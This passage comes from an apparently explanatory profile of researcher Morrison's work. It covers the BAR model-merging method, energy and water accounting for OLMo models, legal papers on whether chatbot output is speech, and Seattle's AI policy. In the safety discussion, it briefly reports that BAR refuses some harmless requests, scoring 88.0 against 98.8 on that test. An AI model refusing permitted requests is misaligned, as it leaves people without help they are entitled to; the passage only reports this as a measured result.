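BAR merges the four new experts and the anchor into one model. The shared layers now differ a little between training runs, so BAR averages them. It keeps weight averaging from the earlier work, but only for layers whose weights have stayed fairly close.

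A small router in each layer learns how much weight to give each expert for each token. The rest of the model stays frozen during this training, and 5% of the SFT data is enough.

The team tested the result on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score is the average of the seven category scores, five of which appear here:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
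| Original chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Plain merging, without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
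| Plain merging, after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

Plain merging, the subject of Morrison's 2024 paper, produced a nearly useless model when the models being merged had been through mid-training, probably because their weights had moved too far apart for averaging to work. The 2024 results still hold for SFT on modest amounts of data, but they don't extend to the longer training that Ai2 now uses to build strong math and code skills.

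BAR's main advantage is that updates take less compute. Suppose a developer adds four domains one at a time, and training on one domain takes one unit of compute. Retraining on all the domains so far at each update takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units in total, while training only the new expert takes 4. For $n$ domains, the totals are $n(n+1)/2$ and $n$. The real saving is somewhat smaller, because each expert trains with the anchor attached and the router needs retraining each time. A developer who adds all four domains at once saves nothing, since retraining then also takes 4 units.

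Replacing one expert works the same way. When the team swapped in a code expert trained with newer data and RLVR, the combined model's code score rose 16.5 points and no other category fell by more than half a point.

Full retraining scored higher than BAR overall and beat it by almost ten points on code. BAR beat retraining without mid-training by 1.3 points, but BAR's math and code experts had been mid-trained. BAR is also a bigger model than the retrained ones, which have a single feed-forward block per layer. Branch-Train-MiX is a fairer comparison on size because it also has five experts, and BAR beat it by 2.4 points.

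The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, despite the abstract's claim of "no degradation to existing domains". The original model had been post-trained for chat and instruction following, so this is the kind of loss the method is supposed to prevent. Every other method tested also lowered the chat score, but both forms of retraining lowered it less than this one did.

The safety result is also mixed. Morrison and colleagues attribute BAR's lead to keeping safety training separate from later reinforcement learning on math and code. BAR resists harmful requests better than the model retrained without mid-training, but it scored 88.0 to that model's 98.8 on a test of whether models answer harmless requests. In 2024, merging had been the best way to avoid refusing such requests.

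Running the model also takes a lot of computation. Mixture-of-experts models usually reduce computation by using only a few experts for each token, but BAR needs at least four of its five. With three, the overall score falls to 36.8. Every expert is built around the original chat model, so moving to a newer one means retraining them all.

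## What has he found and argued about energy use, law and public policy?

Merging and modular training save computing power, and Morrison's two papers on energy use measure the environmental impact of that power. He has also written three papers on AI and the law with David Atkinson, who was at Ai2 for the first and at the University of Texas at Austin for the other two.

### The earlier OLMo models

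Developers who publish environmental figures usually cover only the final training run, and some assume their chips (GPUs) draw maximum power throughout. For *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison, Na and colleagues logged actual GPU power more than once a second on one server per run and scaled the result up to all the servers. They also included earlier experiments in the total and estimated the impact of making the hardware. The models they studied had between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters.

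Total emissions were 493 metric tons of CO2-equivalent, about as much as a year's energy use in 98 American homes produces. Water consumption was 2,769 kiloliters, about what one person in the United States uses in 24.5 years.

The experiments took 813 runs and emitted 159 tons, about a third of the total, while final training emitted 312 tons. The experiments' share of GPU hours was higher, at about 41%. Morrison's 2026 paper gives this earlier figure as roughly 50% of total compute, which is somewhat too high.

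The power logs also showed a problem for electricity grids. A GPU drew over 600 watts while active, but just over 100 whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model. One training run can cause thousands of these swings, which power plants can't easily follow.

Ai2 didn't deploy these models commercially, so the team simulated their use. If requests arrived one per second, OLMo 2 7B would have to answer about a billion of them to emit as much carbon as its training did. If the requests all arrived together and the GPU could process them in large batches, it would have to answer about 21 billion. A model's emissions in use therefore depend heavily on how efficiently its operator serves it.

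### Olmo 3 and the cost of reasoning

The 2026 paper, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, applies much the same method to Olmo 3 and breaks post-training down by stage. Morrison and colleagues estimate the power of the whole data center from the power of its GPUs:

$$P_{\text{datacenter}} = P_{\text{GPU}} \times 1.74 \times 1.2$$

The factor 1.74 adds the rest of the servers and other computing equipment, and 1.2 adds overheads such as cooling. For the 32B reasoning model, the largest item is the GPUs that wrote practice answers during RLVR. They ran for 68,500 GPU hours at an estimated 600 watts, or 41,100 kWh. Multiplying by 1.74 and 1.2 gives 85,817 kWh. Updating the model's weights during RLVR took another 12,148 kWh and DPO took 499, for a total of 98,464 kWh. The local power supply in Texas emits 0.332 kg of CO2 per kWh, so

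$$98{,}464 \times 0.332 \approx 32{,}690 \text{ kg},$$

or about 32.7 metric tons.

Post-training the 32B instruction-following model took 5,659 kWh, about a seventeenth as much as the reasoning model. The reasoning model wrote practice answers averaging over 10,000 tokens and trained for more steps. Writing the answers accounted for 87% of its post-training energy, while the GPUs that updated the weights were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for more answers.

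The 7B pair doesn't support the abstract's general claim that reasoning models take 17 times as much energy to post-train as instruction models. Post-training took 8,524 kWh for the 7B reasoning model and 4,646 kWh for the 7B instruction model, a ratio of about 1.8. The 17-fold gap also leaves out everything the two 32B models share, which took about 1.5 million kWh. With that included, the final 32B reasoning model took only about 6% more energy to train than the instruction model.

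Development, which includes experiments, failed runs and tests of alternative recipes, took 82.2% of GPU hours, not counting the generation of synthetic training data. The share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 91% for every later stage, because each stage brings its own choices of data and settings to test. Using financial disclosures, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of the research group Epoch AI found a similar range, 77–90%, for research spending at three large AI companies, so Ai2's pattern is probably not unique to a small nonprofit.

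| Source of impact | Earlier OLMo models: CO2e (tons) | Water (kL) | Olmo 3: CO2e (tons) | Water (kL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 | 1,921 | 647 | 2,512 |
| Development | 159 | 843 | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Synthetic data | – | – | 675 | 2,621 |
| Making the hardware | 22 | 5 | 172 | 40 |
| Total | 493 | 2,769 | 4,251 | 15,887 |

Olmo 3 used about 12.3 GWh of electricity in all. The paper describes its carbon total as roughly eight times the earlier one, but the earlier paper didn't include the 1.74 factor. Without that factor, the increase is about fivefold.

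These figures come from one developer, and several of the inputs are rough. The 1.74 is a general estimate from Epoch AI, not a measurement of Ai2's servers. GPU makers don't publish their manufacturing impacts, so that row relies on older estimates spread over an assumed four-year life. The synthetic data came from Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee, but the 675 tons exactly match what the Texas data center's overhead and carbon factors would give, so they probably don't reflect conditions at Frontier.

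### Water and disclosure

Morrison and his co-authors argue that AI's water use is mainly an infrastructure problem. The Texas data center recirculates its cooling water, so they count no on-site water use. Power plants consumed all the operational water in the Olmo 3 total, at 1.29 liters per kWh. They want policy to focus on cooling systems and on power sources that need less water, such as wind and solar, rather than on AI workloads.

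The 2025 figures show how much location affects water use. OLMo 2 13B, which Ai2 trained in Iowa, used about 1.5 times as much electricity as the 7B model trained in Texas, but 4.4 times as much water. Still, the argument goes a bit too far, because water use at any one site rises in proportion to energy use, as the paper notes. A workload that takes 17 times the energy also takes 17 times the water. Better infrastructure and smaller workloads would both help.

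The paper ends with four recommendations:

1. Developers should report the costs of every stage, including post-training and data generation.
2. They should include development, even if only as a multiple of the final run.
3. They should disclose the data center's energy and water efficiency, its type of cooling and its sources of power.
4. GPU manufacturers should disclose the impact of making their products.

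The second is the easiest to adopt and would correct the largest omission, since a report covering only Olmo 3's final runs would have understated its compute more than fivefold. The 2025 paper also called for government action to make impacts visible across the whole supply chain, because disclosure was still voluntary for companies.

### Lawsuits and unsettled law

Morrison's first legal paper is a practical guide for developers. In *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson and Morrison (2024) counted the claims in 29 lawsuits against prominent AI companies. Seven appeared at least four times. Four of these concern copyright: direct infringement, two forms of liability for infringement by others, and removing information such as an author's name from a work. The other three are unjust enrichment, negligence and unfair competition. They also list 30 more speculative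 claims and caution that a common claim isn't necessarily a strong one.

It also suggests ways to reduce the risk, some of which fit poorly with fully open models. One is to release datasets in formats that people can't easily read. Another is to train on material that someone else collected.

Three months later, Atkinson and Morrison (2024) questioned that second tactic in *Unsettled Law*, under the heading "data laundering". They ask whether a company should be free to use data it couldn't lawfully copy itself, once a research group has lawfully copied the data and published it for anyone to download. They also ask whether it matters if the company funded the collection. The question bears directly on nonprofits like Ai2 that publish training data, but the paper doesn't answer it.

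*Unsettled Law* covers seven areas of law and urges policymakers to act early, but recommends no specific changes. On copyright, it asks why a company should be able to copy millions of books to train a model when a person who copied them to learn from would face liability. On criminal law, it points out that many crimes require intent, which models lack, so developers might escape liability for harmful acts by their models. But it also says that a model choosing and pursuing a plan "starts to feel very much like 'intent'". A paper Morrison co-wrote a year later relies on the premise that models have no intent.

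### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. If a chatbot's output is speech, a law that restricts its content may have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that virtually nothing a general-purpose model writes qualifies. Jena Hwang is a research scientist at Ai2. Their argument runs as follows:

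1. Speech requires a human who intends to express something. A black armband worn to protest a war is speech, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not. Courts have protected computer code because programmers use it to express ideas.
2. A model has no such intent. It predicts likely tokens, without sentience or self-awareness, and it isn't human.
3. The developer isn't the speaker either. Developers shape the general kinds of output but don't choose or foresee particular replies, and they disclaim them as the company's views.
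4. The user's prompt doesn't determine the wording of the reply. If the user then publishes the text, that is protected speech, but generating it was not.
5. Where there is no speech, nobody has a right to receive it. A person may find deep meaning in a rock in a park, but the city can still remove it.

The paper allows that some outputs could be protected if a developer directed a model toward a particular message. For restrictions on outputs that would predictably affect what people later say, it proposes a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to pass than strict scrutiny. It also argues that protecting outputs would serve none of the usual purposes of free speech and would leave a few companies in control of a powerful technology.

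The fifth premise is the most vulnerable. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) accept that it may be hard to say whether developers have rights in text they couldn't predict. But they think courts may not need to decide, because users have First Amendment rights of their own. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has protected even the speech of foreign propagandists and dead people, because it benefits listeners. Those examples show that a listener's right can survive when the speaker has no rights to assert. They don't quite refute Morrison's side, because the speech still came from humans. The disagreement is over whether a listener's right can survive without any human speaker. The rock example doesn't settle this, because a rock, unlike a language model, can't give readable answers to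 questions about politics.

The third premise can also be challenged. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, compares AI companies to editors, who have a right to choose what they publish. On this view, a company expresses itself through its choice of training data, goals for the model's behavior, and safety limits. Preference tuning, from Morrison's field, is a good example, because the developer's choices often concern tone or values. The paper's reply is that control over a model's general tendencies isn't control over a particular sentence. That seems right for most of a model's output, but less so for a refusal that a company deliberately trained it to give.

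The paper's legal conclusion depends less on the premise that models lack intentions than the structure of its argument suggests. Much of the support for that premise comes from the limits of AI around 2023 and 2024, including a claim that generative AI "cannot make significant innovations", which was out of date by 2026 because of results in mathematics. But the paper also argues that gorillas with intentions and self-awareness would have no speech rights, because they aren't human. If being human is a separate requirement, the legal conclusion could hold even if models turned out to have intentions.

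Branum (2026), who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, names the paper in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* and raises a practical objection. If the law protects human text but not machine text, someone has to tell them apart, and software can't do so reliably. Websites might make everyone prove they are human before posting, which would threaten anonymous speech without showing who wrote a given text. Branum concedes that this problem doesn't arise when a law regulates a known chatbot company. Morrison's paper is mainly about such companies, so the objection is strongest against applying its theory to the internet at large.

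Courts haven't settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a chatbot, the judge was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech" at that early stage. However, she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise. The case settled in January 2026. Lyons (2026) says in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that this court was the first to face the issue, and argues that many chatbot outputs are protected.

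### Seattle's AI policy

Morrison's policy work began before these papers. He says on his website that he is regularly in contact with local, state and federal policymakers, and in spring 2024 he wrote there that he was still leading Ai2's policy efforts. In August 2023 he helped organize a panel on AI regulation with the office of Maria Cantwell, a US senator from Washington State. That November he co-presented to a state government group on using AI responsibly.

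Morrison's best-documented policy work is for Seattle. In May 2023 the city's interim chief technology officer, Jim Loter, set up a team to advise on how city employees should use generative AI. Its six outside members included Morrison, Ai2's director of AI and society Nicole DeCario, and the linguist Emily Bender. Morrison's First Amendment paper later adopted Bender's description of language models as "stochastic parrots".

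After seven hour-long meetings, the team recommended in the City of Seattle's *Generative AI Policy Recommendations Report* (2023) that the mayor and council jointly adopt principles for responsible AI. Its other main recommendations were that the city create a program to carry out those principles, that the program have authority over every department, and that the technology officer issue detailed rules. The team warned that rules from the technology officer alone might lack authority.

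The proposed rules would have required employees to review AI output before each official use. Departments would have had to label all AI-generated images and video, and text where AI wrote a significant part. The rules would also have barred employees from putting confidential data into prompts and outside companies from training their models on city data. One of the seven principles mentions benefits to the environment, but none of the detailed rules would have required vendors to provide information about energy or water, which Morrison's later papers call for disclosing. The report doesn't record who proposed what, so his influence on it is unknown.

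Loter's policy followed in November 2023 and kept the seven principles, human review and attribution. Seattle did not mention the proposed program or a joint resolution in its announcement, so the policy may have been narrower than the team wanted. DeCario and Morrison still praised the city's "values-driven approach" in a joint statement and hoped its policies would "provide a blueprint for other municipalities".

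Neither that statement nor Morrison's website gives a view on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risk. His legal position doesn't reliably indicate his view on either. Peter Salib, in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), also argues that outputs are unprotected, but to allow safety laws against dangers such as bioterrorism and crippling cyberattacks. Atkinson and colleagues put more weight on misinformation and the power of a few companies.
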